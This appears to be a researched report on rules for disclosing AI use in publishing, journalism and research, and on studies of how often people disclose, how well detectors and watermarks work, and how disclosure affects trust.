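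Valve, the company that runs the games store Steam, published a similar rule in January 2024. Each game's store page shows much of what the developer declares. Valve asks developers separately about material they made with AI in advance and material that AI generates during play. For the second kind, developers must also describe how they will stop the AI from producing illegal content. Steam buyers can therefore learn more about AI in a game than Amazon buyers could about AI in a book, although Valve also relies largely on what sellers tell it.

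### What newsrooms ban, disclose and approve

Governments have mostly left news organisations to set their own rules for AI, though India has gone a little further. In November 2026, its government sent digital news publishers and streaming services an advisory that named AI-generated content as one of nine areas needing greater care, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre asks OTT platforms, news sites to time-stamp visuals* (2026).

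Newsroom standards rely more on bans than the laws do. In August 2023 the Associated Press told its journalists they could experiment with ChatGPT but not use it to create publishable content, and should treat anything it produced as unvetted source material. It also barred them from using generative AI to add or remove elements in photographs, video or audio. They could use an AI-generated picture if it was the subject of a story and a caption identified it as AI-generated. Under those standards, the swimming pool reporter could not have built her article on a chatbot's draft, and the picture editor could not have added the spectators even with a label.

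Reuters editors were more open to AI in the principles they sent to staff in 2023. They allowed content that relies on AI, made journalists responsible for approving it, and promised to tell readers about it. In June 2025, the BBC took a similar approach when it announced a trial of AI-generated summaries. A journalist had to check and edit each summary before publication, and the BBC said it would tell readers that AI had helped. Telling readers goes beyond what EU law now normally requires for reviewed text.

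The Associated Press's stricter rule for photographs makes sense for the same reason as the journals' rule for microscope pictures. Readers cannot learn from a label how many people were really in the public gallery.

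## How often do people disclose, and can an omission be detected?

Studies of research papers have produced estimates of compliance with AI disclosure rules ranging from about 0.1% to 64%. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge in AI-assisted Academic Writing* (He and Bu, 2025) obtained the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that only 76 disclosed help from AI with the writing. The 64% figure comes from *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026), which looked for disclosures in papers submitted to the machine learning conference ICLR for 2026.

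He and Bu also checked 5,114 leading journals for AI policies in January 2025. About 70% had one, and nearly all of these required disclosure. In a larger set of 5.2 million abstracts, estimated AI use grew about as fast in journals with a policy as in those without. This comparison may understate the policies' effect, because the researchers didn't know when each journal had introduced its policy, and some policies may have been too recent to affect published papers. The share of papers disclosing AI use rose from 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% in early 2025.

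### How researchers estimate actual use

A low disclosure rate is only a problem if many more authors used AI, so researchers also need an estimate of actual use. He and Bu base theirs mainly on adjectives. Language models use some words, such as "pivotal", much more often than human authors do. If a large group of abstracts is a mixture of human and AI text, the frequency of each adjective should lie somewhere between its frequency in human text and its frequency in AI text:

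observed frequency = (1 − α) × human frequency + α × AI frequency

Here α is the share of AI text in the group. If an adjective appears in 1% of human abstracts, 11% of AI abstracts and 3% of the abstracts from one month, then α for that month is 20%. The real method uses all the adjectives together and chooses the α that makes the observed counts most probable (maximum likelihood estimation).

This can work well for a group of papers but be useless for judging a single one. In the invented example, 30 of every 1,000 abstracts contain the adjective, and humans wrote eight of those 30. An editor who accused all 30 authors would be wrong about eight and would miss 178 of the 200 AI abstracts.

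The em-dash, which many people treat as a sign of AI writing, has the same weakness. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026) found em-dashes in the discussion sections of 32.1% of the 2025 medical preprints that declared AI use and 19.9% of those that didn't. Some of the second group presumably came from authors who used AI without declaring it, but plenty of people used em-dashes before chatbots existed.

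The words that suggest AI use also change over time. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (Cokyasar, 2026) tracked 31 of them in engineering abstracts. By 2025 they were about twice as common as expected from earlier trends, but between the first and second halves of that year "showcase" fell by 34% and "crucial" by 21%, while "paradigm" rose by 78%. Gray notes that authors began to avoid some of the best-known words soon after researchers publicised them in 2024, either to improve their style or to hide their use of AI.

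For early 2025, He and Bu estimate that about 40 papers showed statistical signs of AI for every one that disclosed it. Some of the papers that didn't disclose AI use may have broken no rule, because some journals do not require authors to disclose light polishing. Word counts can't distinguish a paper that a model drafted from one it only polished.

### Why the rates differ so much

Several other studies fall between the two extremes. Cokyasar searched the full text of a random sample of engineering articles, including many behind paywalls. Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*, searched the acknowledgements in one medical journal, *JAMA Network Open*. In *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI in Medical Journals*, Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues used what authors told journals at submission,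 as did AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues (2026) in *Self-Disclosed Use of AI in Research Submissions to BMJ Journals*.

| Study | Papers | Where authors disclosed | Share disclosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and Bu | 75,172 published papers in many fields, from 2023 | Methods or acknowledgements | 0.1% |
| Wolfrath and colleagues | 7,251 articles in one medical journal, January 2022 to March 2025 | Acknowledgements | 0.2% |
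| Perlis and colleagues | 82,829 submissions to 13 medical journals, September 2023 to May 2025 | Required question at submission | 2.7% |
| Cokyasar | Engineering articles published in 2025 | Anywhere outside the reference list | 3.7% |
| AlFayyad and colleagues | 25,114 submissions to 49 medical journals, April to November 2024 | Required disclosure at submission | 5.7% |
| Mohapatra and Pruthi | 3,216 papers accepted at EMNLP 2025, a language technology conference | Paper or submission checklist | 40% |
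| Mohapatra and Pruthi | 19,525 submissions to ICLR 2026 | Separate section of the paper | 64% |

Part of the difference comes from which papers the researchers could obtain. The links that He and Bu used to download papers lead mostly to open-access versions, and Cokyasar thinks this is why they found few papers from Elsevier, which asks authors for a separate AI declaration. In his own sample, 7.0% of Elsevier's 2025 articles had a statement about AI writing help, compared with 1.4% at Wiley and none at the American Chemical Society. Of the 98 articles with a statement, 79 were Elsevier's. All the papers are from engineering and the same year, so this is fairly good evidence that a prominent, standard place for the declaration leads more authors to disclose, although the publishers may also attract different authors.

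Asking authors whether they used AI isn't enough to get them to disclose it. The medical journals studied by Perlis and colleagues and by AlFayyad and colleagues required every author to answer, and very few declared any AI use. In surveys, between 28% and 76% of researchers say they use AI. Some of them may not have used it for a particular manuscript, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap between the surveys and the declarations.

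Readers may see even fewer disclosures of AI use than editors do. Authors declared AI use in 4.1% of submissions to *JAMA Network Open*, but Wolfrath and colleagues found a disclosure of AI writing help in only 0.2% of the journal's published articles. Their study begins before ChatGPT's release and leaves out uses such as coding, so the true difference is smaller than the gap between these two figures.

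Norms in computer science probably explain much of the rest. Its researchers build these tools, and admitting to using one may harm them less than it would harm a doctor. ICLR also threatened to reject papers that broke its AI policies. Its 2026 submissions are more recent than most of the papers in the other studies, so more of their authors will have used AI. No study varied one of these factors while holding the others constant, so nobody can say how much of the 64% is due to the separate section.

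### What authors disclose and what readers expect

Mohapatra and Pruthi also surveyed 109 computer scientists, who rated how necessary disclosure is for 21 research tasks, from 1 (no need to disclose) to 5 (always necessary). Generating synthetic data scored highest, at 4.02, followed by tasks such as proposing new hypotheses (3.54). Writing or editing code scored 2.96 and finding literature 2.46, while editing a paper for readability was near the bottom. Ratings rose by about half a point if the AI did most of the work under loose supervision, and fell by almost as much if a human led the work and checked it closely. Participants volunteered for the survey, so they may care about disclosure more than their colleagues do.

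Authors mostly disclose using AI for editing. Among the ICLR statements, 96.5% mentioned editing and 2.1% mentioned synthetic data. That difference alone doesn't show selective disclosure, since far more papers need editing than need synthetic data. Gray has better evidence. In a sample of published statements, about 80% of the authors reported using AI for proofreading or editing and only 3.5% for generating text. But in an early 2024 survey of researchers in 20 countries, about as many said they used ChatGPT for first drafts (12.5%) as for proofreading (13%).

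In the survey by Mohapatra and Pruthi, 71% of participants expected authors to say that they take responsibility for AI-assisted work, but only 23% of the ICLR disclosure statements and 2% of the EMNLP ones did so. Almost half of the ICLR statements listed things the authors had *not* used AI for, which participants considered the least necessary detail.

Mohapatra and Pruthi found one statement repeated word for word in 95 different ICLR submissions, which did not share authors. In it, the authors say that a language model helped with rephrasing, grammar and flow but had no part in the ideas or experiments, and that they take full responsibility. The commercial detector Pangram classified the statement as AI-generated, so some authors may have asked a chatbot to write their disclosure.

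Readers have little reason to believe the copied statement, because authors who paste in a ready-made denial may not have considered whether it fits their own work. It may still be true of many of the 95 papers, and it contains all the details that survey participants expected. Mohapatra and Pruthi recommend a new template with blanks where authors state which tasks involved AI and how they checked the results. Authors could copy that too, but an empty or generic answer about checking would be easier to spot.

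### Why people stay silent

Some researchers admit to concealing AI use. Gray cites a 2025 Springer Nature survey in which respondents said they had not disclosed about half of their use of language models. Among doctoral students and early-career researchers, the figure was over three quarters. Because these are self-reports, the true figures could be higher.

Requiring people to disclose AI use doesn't guarantee that they will. *Structuring Transparency* (2026) describes a study by Gonsalves at King's Business School, where students had to complete an AI declaration on their coursework cover sheet and 74% left it blank. In interviews, students said they feared academic consequences, found the guidelines ambiguous, saw staff enforce them inconsistently, and were influenced by what other students did. To them, signing felt like admitting to plagiarism. Researchers may have similar fears,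 and experiments on trust suggest that these fears have some basis.

The American Association for Cancer Research also requires authors to disclose AI use. Fewer than a quarter did so, according to a *Nature* report that Price (2025) quotes in *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews*. The association compared authors' disclosures with a detector's results, and researchers have done the same with newspapers.

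### Newspapers and platforms

*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest audit of American newspapers, covering 186,507 online articles that 1,528 newspapers published between June and September 2025. The AI detector Pangram classified 9.1% of the articles as partly or wholly AI-generated. The researchers then read 200 of the flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found a disclosure in seven. Only 14 of the 200 newspapers had a public AI policy, and two of those prohibited AI.

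Two of the study's co-authors work for Pangram, so it matters that the researchers also tested the detector on articles from before ChatGPT. It flagged five of 5,029 opinion pieces, or 0.1%. If its error rate is the same on newer articles, only about one in a hundred flagged articles was written entirely by a human. Some failures to disclose may still be innocent, because a flag doesn't show what the AI did. One article contained a quotation that seemed to be AI-generated, and the reporter may have received it that way from the source.

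AI use was much more common in small newspapers than large ones, at 9.3% of articles in papers with a circulation below 100,000 and 1.7% in the others. The swimming pool story, which a regional reporter reworked from a chatbot's draft, would be fairly typical. Russell and colleagues checked 100 articles that Pangram classified as AI-generated and 100 that it classified as human-written, and found at least one fabricated or false claim in 41 of the AI articles and five of the human ones. Readers of those 41 articles would have had good reason to want a warning, although the comparison doesn't prove that AI caused the errors, since newspapers that publish chatbot drafts may also employ fewer editors.

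Auditors of social media can check for missing labels without a detector by uploading AI-generated posts themselves. Because they know how each post was made, any missing label is a real omission by the platform. In October 2025 the publication Indicator reported that it had uploaded several hundred AI-generated images and videos to five large platforms, and that only about 30% received a label.

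### Text classifiers

A text classifier estimates from the writing alone whether AI produced it. Developers train the classifier on human and AI texts, then set a threshold score above which it flags a text as AI-written. A lower threshold catches more AI text but also wrongly flags more human text.

Classifiers have improved greatly. Evanko and Di Natale, in *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, tested one on 18,467 abstracts that authors had submitted before ChatGPT's release, and it wrongly flagged 40 of them, or 0.22%. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, report even lower error rates for the newest systems. Pangram 4.1 flagged none of 9,687 human texts, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose model, flagged one after a simple prompt. Both caught 97% of the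 texts that were entirely AI-generated. (One of the study's co-authors works for Pangram.)

In May 2026, critics accused the eventual winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI, and many people mocked the magazine Granta for investigating by asking Claude. Desai and colleagues think this approach would have been reasonable a few months later. The prizewinner was cleared of misconduct.

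The low error rates apply to texts that the researchers could trust were written by people, and newer writing is harder to test. On 1,000 news articles published after the models' release, the models flagged as AI-written between 0.5% and 5% of the ones that Pangram considered human. Some of these may be AI text that Pangram missed. AI prose is also harder to detect when a person had the ideas and a model wrote or edited the text. Claude Fable 5.2 recognised it in 81% of these cases.

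Even when a detector correctly flags AI text, the writer may not have broken a disclosure rule. The tool that Evanko and Di Natale used could not tell whether AI had drafted, translated or edited a text. Detectors can also miss AI use. Wolfrath and colleagues found disclosures of AI writing help in 15 articles, but their detector flagged only six of them. The other nine may have contained too little AI text to reach its 10% threshold.

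Brandt, the invented sleep researcher, could also ask a model why the studies disagree and then write its explanation in her own words. Desai and colleagues tested whether models can recognise AI ideas in human prose, using stories that people had written from a model's ideas. Claude Fable 5.2 classified 98% of these stories correctly and Gemini 4 Argon 30%. An explanation in a scientific paper may be harder to classify because it leaves the author much less freedom than a story does.

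An editor who asks a general-purpose model whether a manuscript was AI-generated could easily learn who wrote it, which would compromise anonymous peer review. In the same study, Claude Fable 5.2 named a co-author of 46% of recent research preprints from the text alone. A reviewer for Elsevier who used a model this way would also break the publisher's rule against uploading manuscripts.

### How many accused authors are innocent?

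To estimate how likely an accused author is to be innocent, an editor needs to know both the detector's error rate and what share of the manuscripts contain AI text.

Suppose a publisher checks 10,000 manuscripts with a detector that catches 97% of AI text and wrongly flags only 0.5% of human text. If 1% of the manuscripts contain AI text, the detector catches 97 of those 100 and wrongly flags about 50 of the other 9,900. The publisher therefore accuses about 147 authors, and about a third of them are innocent.

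The table shows how the result changes with the error rate and the share of AI text. The error rates cover the range that Desai and colleagues found, from the trusted human texts to the new news articles.

| Human texts wrongly flagged | Innocent authors if 10% of manuscripts contain AI text | Innocent authors if 1% do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 of 971 accused (0.1%) | 1 of 98 accused (1%) |
| 0.5% | 45 of 1,015 accused (4%) | 50 of 147 accused (34%) |
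| 5% | 450 of 1,420 accused (32%) | 495 of 592 accused (84%) |

The share of flags that are false varies just as much between real studies. In 2024, Evanko and Di Natale flagged 2,749 of 11,959 abstracts. At their measured error rate, about 20 of those flags, less than 1%, would be false. Wolfrath and colleagues flagged only 195 of 7,251 articles. Before generative AI was common, their detector had flagged up to 2.2% of articles in a single month. If its true error rate was 1%, about 70 of the 195 flags were false.

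These calculations count an author as innocent only if the text contains no AI writing. But a detector could correctly flag an author who broke no rule, either because the journal exempts grammar correction and the author used AI only for that, or because the author disclosed the AI use in the cover letter. The share of accused authors who broke no rule is therefore probably higher than the figure in the table.

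Errors matter less when researchers only want a total, because they can correct for them:

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

In the worst case in the table, the detector flags 592 of 10,000 manuscripts, or 5.9%. The formula correctly gives (5.9 − 5) ÷ (97 − 5), or about 1%. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) also adjusted for its detectors' error rates when it estimated that about one in four crawlable web pages contained AI text in August 2026. Without the adjustments, the share for the years before commercial language models would have been much too high. However, no formula can identify which 97 of the 592 accused authors used AI.

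### Watermarks and signed metadata

Toolmakers can make detection more reliable by marking the output as their system produces it. One method for text works because a language model often has several suitable choices for the next word. A secret key divides the possible words into two halves at each step, and the model slightly favours one half. Readers don't notice this, but software with the key can count how many words come from the favoured half.

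In a human text of 200 words, about 100 should come from the favoured half, give or take seven. Fewer than one such text in 50,000 would reach 130, so chance is a very poor explanation for a count that high. Unlike a classifier, this test has a false-alarm rate that its designers can calculate in advance. However, it needs a reasonably long text, because about one human text in eight would reach the same proportion in 20 words, with 13 from the favoured half.

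Human editing also weakens the signal. Brandt accepted only about half of the model's suggestions. If half of the words in a 200-word passage are hers, the expected count falls from 130 to 115. About one in 50 human-written texts would also reach 115, so that count isn't enough to justify an accusation.

With signed metadata, the tool attaches a record to the file, such as a statement that AI added part of a picture. The tool signs the record with a secret cryptographic key, and the signature ties the record to that exact file. Anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the record and whether the file has changed since. A valid record could prove that an AI tool had changed the photograph of the council meeting.

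Ordinary editing and publishing can remove both kinds of mark. A valid mark is strong evidence that AI was involved, but a missing one is hardly evidence either way, because the author may have used no AI, the tool may not add marks, or the mark may have been lost.

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act should make marks much more common. It requires providers to mark AI-generated or AI-altered text, images, audio and video in a format that software can detect. The marks must be effective, robust, reliable and compatible with other systems, as far as technically feasible. Assistive functions for standard editing are exempt. The duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems, and systems already on the market had until 2 December.

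Brandt worked with her model from 2 to 20 November. If the model was on the European market before August, its provider did not yet have to mark anything the model wrote for her. Providers also did not have to mark older AI texts and pictures, which will circulate for years, so for some time most unmarked AI content may be legal.

The marking duty is also poorly suited to what journals want to know. The European Commission exempts AI translation from marking, while Elsevier requires authors to disclose it. A mark can show an editor that a paragraph passed through an AI system, but not whether the author mentioned the system in a cover letter.

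### Which claims on a usage card can be checked?

Brandt states on her card that she used Claude Opus 5.5 between 2 and 20 November 2026. An investigator could check this against her account history, saved conversations and bills. The text itself may also offer some evidence. Desai and colleagues found that two leading models could name the company behind 98% of texts generated by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google systems. The two models were much less reliable on texts from other companies' systems, and usually mistook Moonshot's Kimi K3 for Claude. AI had written all of the test texts in full, and they were stories, news articles and opinion pieces, so a lightly polished research paper would be harder to attribute.

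Her records are more useful for confirming what is on the card than for showing that the card is complete. If she also used a personal account to ask a different chatbot about her results, the history she hands over wouldn't show it. The company that runs that chatbot might still have a record, but a journal has no power to demand it.

The researcher's claim about how carefully she reviewed the output is the hardest to check. She says two authors read 200 of the abstracts the model rejected and restored three. A log could show when each of them recorded a decision, and 200 decisions in four minutes would be strong evidence that they hadn't read the abstracts carefully. But even if the log showed that the review took four hours, it couldn't show whether they were paying attention.

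An investigator could instead test the result of the review by reading the same 200 abstracts. If she found 12 that met the criteria where Brandt had found three, Brandt's check was evidently poor. This works because the abstracts are still available and someone else can apply the same criteria. But it catches carelessness only when it caused an error. If the model made no mistakes in a passage, the text would be the same whether the reviewer checked it carefully or never looked at it.

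Mirończuk favours evidence of this kind, such as documented workflows, over a detector's score for the finished text. He cites Hu's warning that the prospect of detection puts a "style tax" on researchers, who simplify their grammar and flatten their prose so that nobody mistakes it for a machine's. But documentation requires authors to keep drafts and conversations that they may not want anyone to read.

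Despite those drawbacks, disclosure can help honest authors. Mohapatra and Pruthi point out that if a detector later flags a paper, an earlier disclosure is evidence of how much AI the author used. An author who used no AI has no AI conversations to show, so her best defence is probably a series of dated drafts.

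## Do people trust someone less for disclosing AI use?

Readers may trust an author less as soon as they see that she has disclosed using AI, though the disclosure also gives her something to point to if a detector later flags her paper. A disclosure penalty is the drop in trust, or in the rating of a work, that follows when its maker says they used AI. The best-known evidence for it is *The transparency dilemma* (2025), in which Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona report 13 experiments. In every one, people had less trust in those who disclosed AI use than in those who did not.

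### Thirteen experiments

In the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025), an article for general readers, Schilke and Reimann put the total at more than 5,000 participants. Other accounts differ; *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), for example, gives more than 3,000. The participants judged supervisors, subordinates, professors, analysts, creative workers and investment funds. They included members of the public, students, legal analysts and hiring managers, as the two researchers explain in EGADE's *I Use AI at Work*. The tasks included writing routine emails and job application letters, estimating tax refunds and designing advertisements.

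*Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports how much trust fell in three cases. Students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned he had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when the firms' advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. These percentages depend partly on how the researchers number their scales. A fall from 5 to 4 is 20%, but if the scale started at 0 instead of 1, the same fall would be from 4 to 3, or 25%.

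In the grading experiment, students had less trust in the professor who used AI than in the one who used a teaching assistant, according to Mirjam Glessmer's reading notes on the paper (2025). Both professors had handed over some of the work, so delegation alone cannot explain the difference. Glessmer also quotes a finding that people trust someone who uses AI for a task even less than they trust an AI system doing the same task alone. Schilke and Reimann attribute this to uncertainty about which parts the person did.

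Trust still fell when the disclosure was softened, such as by saying that AI had only proofread the text or that a human had reviewed the output. It fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. People who liked technology or thought AI was accurate lost less trust, but still lost some. Familiarity with AI and frequent use of it made no detectable difference, so many participants presumably trusted others less for something they did themselves.

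If these results apply to journals, Elsevier's standard assurance that the author has reviewed the text will not fully protect an author such as Hanna Brandt from losing trust.

### Why trust falls

Schilke and Reimann argue that people trust someone less after a disclosure because AI use seems less legitimate, meaning less proper or acceptable in its setting. People expect a professor to grade and a manager to judge job applicants, and they learn from a disclosure that someone has departed from this. Three of the 13 experiments support the explanation. In their 2026 paper *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, they tried to break legitimacy into parts.

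The researchers first asked 130 Americans to imagine an acquaintance in human resources who says she has started using ChatGPT to shortlist job applicants. Seventy-six had concerns about whether this was appropriate. Some found it unusual, some thought she was taking the easy route, and some found it insincere. The other 54 had no concerns, so an average fall in trust does not mean that everyone objects. The researchers gave the 76 definitions of three kinds of legitimacy before asking how the acquaintance might have violated each, so the answers do not show what people would have said unprompted. The researchers disclose that they used ChatGPT to score the answers and then reviewed its scores.

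In the experiment that followed, 94 people imagined working in a warehouse and read a letter in which the managing director dismissed a colleague. Half saw that the director had drafted it with ChatGPT. The others saw only a spinning loading symbol. Average trust in the director was 2.81 without the disclosure and 2.38 with it, a difference of 0.46 standard deviations. About 63% of the time, a random person from the group without the disclosure would trust the director more than a random person from the other group. Because there were so few participants, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from close to zero to almost twice as large, but a replication found the same pattern.

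Participants who saw the disclosure also rated the director's working practices as less typical, and the director himself as less committed and less authentic. Schilke and Reimann think these judgments come in a sequence. Something unusual makes people wary, they then question the person's effort and sincerity, and they lose trust if they find these lacking. The data fit this sequence but cannot establish it, because the researchers measured the judgments and did not vary them separately. A participant who already distrusted the director might have called him uncommitted for that reason.

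A dismissal letter is also close to the worst case for using AI, because most people would want an employer to take personal care over it. They may be more forgiving of an AI-drafted delivery schedule.

### Is the penalty for using AI or for admitting it?

Someone who reads the dismissal letter without a disclosure will probably assume that the director wrote it himself. The experiment therefore compares someone who admits using AI with someone who appears not to have used it, and the difference in trust could be a reaction to the AI use, the admission, or both. Schilke and Reimann believe the admission itself matters because it draws attention to the practice. As evidence, they report that the penalty in their 2025 experiments appeared whether or not people already knew that AI was involved.

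*The AI penalty and disclosure paradox* (Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins, 2026) used a different design, and its results suggest that much of the reaction is to the use of AI rather than to its disclosure. The researchers showed 547 people a work email or a social media post in favour of remote work by somebody called JT. They then told participants either that JT had written it alone, that he had used AI to refine and present his thoughts, or that he had left the writing entirely to AI without oversight. JT himself disclosed nothing. The table gives the average trust in him on a scale from 1 to 7.

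| How JT wrote it | Work email | Social media post |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 5.53 | 5.59 |
| With AI help | 5.38 | 4.80 |
| Entirely by AI | 4.11 | 4.15 |

JT lost trust even though he had admitted nothing, so softer wording would not have prevented this. The size of the loss depended heavily on how he had used AI. When he left the text entirely to AI, trust in him fell by about 1.4 points in both settings. When AI helped him write it, trust fell by 0.8 points on social media but only 0.15 in the email, which was not statistically significant. The email result is the clearest exception to the penalty among these studies, but with about 90 people in each group, the figures are also compatible with a loss of up to roughly 0.4 points.

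Participants also rated disclosing AI help with writing as important, at 5.40 out of 7 on average. When asked how they would view a text with such a disclosure, they gave an average answer of 4.17, where 4 is neutral. This was a fairly good prediction for the email, since the question was about AI help and people hardly marked JT down for that. For the social media post, they probably failed to foresee how harsh they would be.

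### At work, in writing and in peer review

Some studies find that people rate the AI user lower but not the work. McGuire's *Creative Collaboration With Artificial Intelligence Negatively Impacts Creator Reputation* uses three experiments and a field survey to compare creators who worked with AI with creators who worked with another person. People rated the work about the same, but thought less of the creators who had used AI and believed they had put in less effort. Sahebi and colleagues cite a similar result from Reif and colleagues (2025), who found that employees and job applicants who use AI tools seem less competent and less motivated.

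*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* reports that people also rate creative writing lower when they believe that an AI model wrote it or helped to write it, based on 16 experiments with 27,491 participants. This is much stronger evidence than any single experiment on trust, but it measures how people judge the writing rather than how much they trust the writer.

The effect of disclosure also depends on the kind of text. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) analysed 990 evaluations and found that disclosure made writers seem less trustworthy, less caring and less competent. The effect was strongest in interpersonal writing and weaker among readers who knew more about AI. Brandt's paper isn't interpersonal writing, so this evidence suggests she would probably lose less trust by disclosing than someone who sends an AI-written apology.

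The evidence for research papers is mixed. *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study by Hadan and colleagues in which peer reviewers often found AI-augmented submissions more polished but less substantive. The reviewers considered a paper less credible if they suspected AI use, and their suspicions were often wrong. A paper written without AI can therefore lose credibility too.

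Akpinar and colleagues' own results suggest the opposite. They asked 69 people, most of them with experience of machine learning research, to rate abstracts. Half were told whether each abstract was written by a human, written by AI or edited by AI, and the others had to guess. On a scale from −2 to 2, average trust in AI-edited abstracts was 0.28 among those who guessed and 0.83 among those who were told, so disclosure seemed to increase trust.

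But trust in *human-written* abstracts was also higher among readers who knew which abstracts were which, at 0.78 compared with 0.38 among those asked to guess. Guessing may have made readers suspicious of every abstract. If so, the informed readers' higher trust only reflects the absence of that suspicion. It is more useful to compare ratings within the informed group, who trusted AI-edited abstracts (0.83) no less than human-written ones (0.78). The study is small, and all the participants had used language models themselves, so it is weak evidence of how a medical journal's readers would respond.

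Another exception is *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), a study with 40 participants in which a one-line notice did not lower trust in a news article or its publisher. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) cites an advertising study in which disclosure had both positive and negative effects. The paper also notes that the evidence it reviews comes only from American, British and Dutch samples.

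These studies provide good evidence that people think less of someone who hands over personal or creative work to AI. It is much less certain that colleagues or fellow researchers mind some help with wording.

Nearly all of this evidence also comes from one-off judgments about strangers. Schilke and Reimann acknowledge that their results may not carry over to established relationships. A reader who has seen a reporter get hundreds of facts right over ten years may not trust her much less after she discloses using a chatbot. He could also lose more trust in her than in a stranger, if he feels he had been relying on her own judgment. Participants in these studies lose nothing by misjudging someone, whereas an editor who rejects a reliable reporter has to find another one.

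### When somebody else reveals it

Disclosing AI use lowered trust in Schilke and Reimann's 2025 experiments, but it lowered trust less than having undisclosed use exposed by someone else.

Long, Oyewole and colleagues ran a similar experiment in December 2024, reported in *The Disclosure Dilemma*. They showed 1,500 Americans four health messages from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. One group saw a notice that AI had generated the messages, a second saw a notice that AI had edited them, a third saw a notice denying AI use, and a fourth saw no notice. A fifth group was told that AI had generated the messages, but only after reading all four. The messages were real posts from the CDC's Instagram account and, as far as the researchers knew, AI had generated none of them, so differences in quality cannot explain the results.

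The late revelation damaged the CDC's credibility more than the early notice did and made the agency seem less transparent. Long and colleagues write in their abstract that the early notice preserved the agency's credibility, but in their introduction they write that disclosure reduced its perceived trustworthiness and expertise. People who saw the early notice also retained 17% less of the health information.

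These results allow a rough calculation of when honesty pays. Suppose that disclosing the chatbot costs the reporter *d* points of her readers' trust. If she says nothing, she loses *e* points if someone exposes her and nothing if nobody does. With a probability *p* of exposure, her expected loss from silence is *p* × *e*. Disclosure protects her readers' trust only if this is greater than *d*, which means:

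p > d ÷ e

Suppose, for illustration, that disclosing AI use lowers trust by 10 points and being exposed lowers it by 15. Staying silent then loses less trust on average unless the chance of exposure is above two in three. If exposure lowers trust by 40 points, disclosure is better once that chance is above one in four. Schilke and Reimann found that exposure reduces trust more than disclosure does, but disclosure is the better choice only if exposure is much worse or fairly likely.

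Undisclosed AI use in a single article is usually unlikely to be exposed, because someone has to check the text, the check has to detect the AI, and the news has to reach readers. Even with a detector that catches 97% of fully AI-generated text, a newspaper that checks one article in five would catch only about 19% of such articles, and fewer if reporters rework the drafts. Readers are unlikely to suspect AI use either. Long and colleagues found that people did not suspect AI when nobody mentioned it, and Katie Couric Media's *Most People Don't Realize When a Personal Message They Receive Was Written* reports that experiments on personal messages also found no suspicion.

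The risk of exposure grows with each undisclosed AI-drafted article. If each one has a 5% chance of being exposed, the chance that at least one of 22 is exposed is about 68%, just above the two-in-three threshold. This assumes that the risks are independent and that exposure and disclosure each reduce trust in the reporter only once. A reporter who uses a chatbot every week therefore has a stronger selfish reason to disclose it than one who tries it once.

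Employers can raise *p*. Schilke and Reimann suggest that organisations with compulsory disclosure should enforce it, for example with AI detectors. Otherwise people who comply lose trust, while those who hide their AI use avoid that loss. But if a detector wrongly flags a human text, its writer can lose as much trust as someone caught hiding AI use.

Many people seem to have reached a similar conclusion. FIU News' *Artists and writers are often hesitant to disclose they've collaborated with AI* cites a 2025 survey in which nearly half of employees concealed their use of AI tools, often because they feared others would think they were cutting corners. In the DAISY study of disclosure forms by Ahmetoglu and colleagues, some academics said they would keep a disclosure "high level" or mention only substantial use because they worried about readers' reactions. A vague statement offers some protection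 against exposure and gives readers less to object to, but it may not preserve much trust, given what Schilke and Reimann found about softer wording.

University of Economics – Varna summarises a study by Vetter and colleagues (2025) in which students who disclosed AI use were more likely to face accusations than those who hid it. Students who disclose may also use AI more heavily, so disclosure may not explain the difference. But a student who hears about the result will probably still add it to *d*.

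The calculation covers only the writer's own interest. It leaves out the harm to readers, who go on trusting her on a false assumption when she does not disclose her AI use and nobody finds out.

### The Replicant Effect

In a 2019 study, before most people had used a chatbot, Jakesch and colleagues showed participants identical Airbnb profiles that people had written, but described some as the work of AI. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues, 2026), this description lowered trust only when participants believed they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles. Jakesch and colleagues named this the Replicant Effect, after the artificial humans in the film *Blade Runner*.

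One explanation is that people judge by comparison. Guests can't distinguish between hosts by their AI use if every host uses it, but if only some do, a guest may wonder why a particular host didn't make the effort to write a few sentences.

If this holds beyond Airbnb, the penalty should be worst while AI use is common but not universal, and should fade once readers take it for granted. Schilke and Reimann's theory implies the same, since a practice that everybody considers normal no longer triggers the initial suspicion. Their finding about frequent AI users is a reason for doubt, because these people should already be more forgiving if familiarity were enough. They may be used to AI in their own work but still believe that other people should do without it, and that belief would have to change for the penalty to fade.

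Low disclosure rates probably slow the change. Suppose that 50 of 100 reporters use a chatbot and five of them say so. Readers see five AI users and 95 apparent non-users, so the five look unusual. If all 50 disclosed, none would stand out. Each reporter would lose less trust by disclosing if the others did too, so each has a reason to wait.

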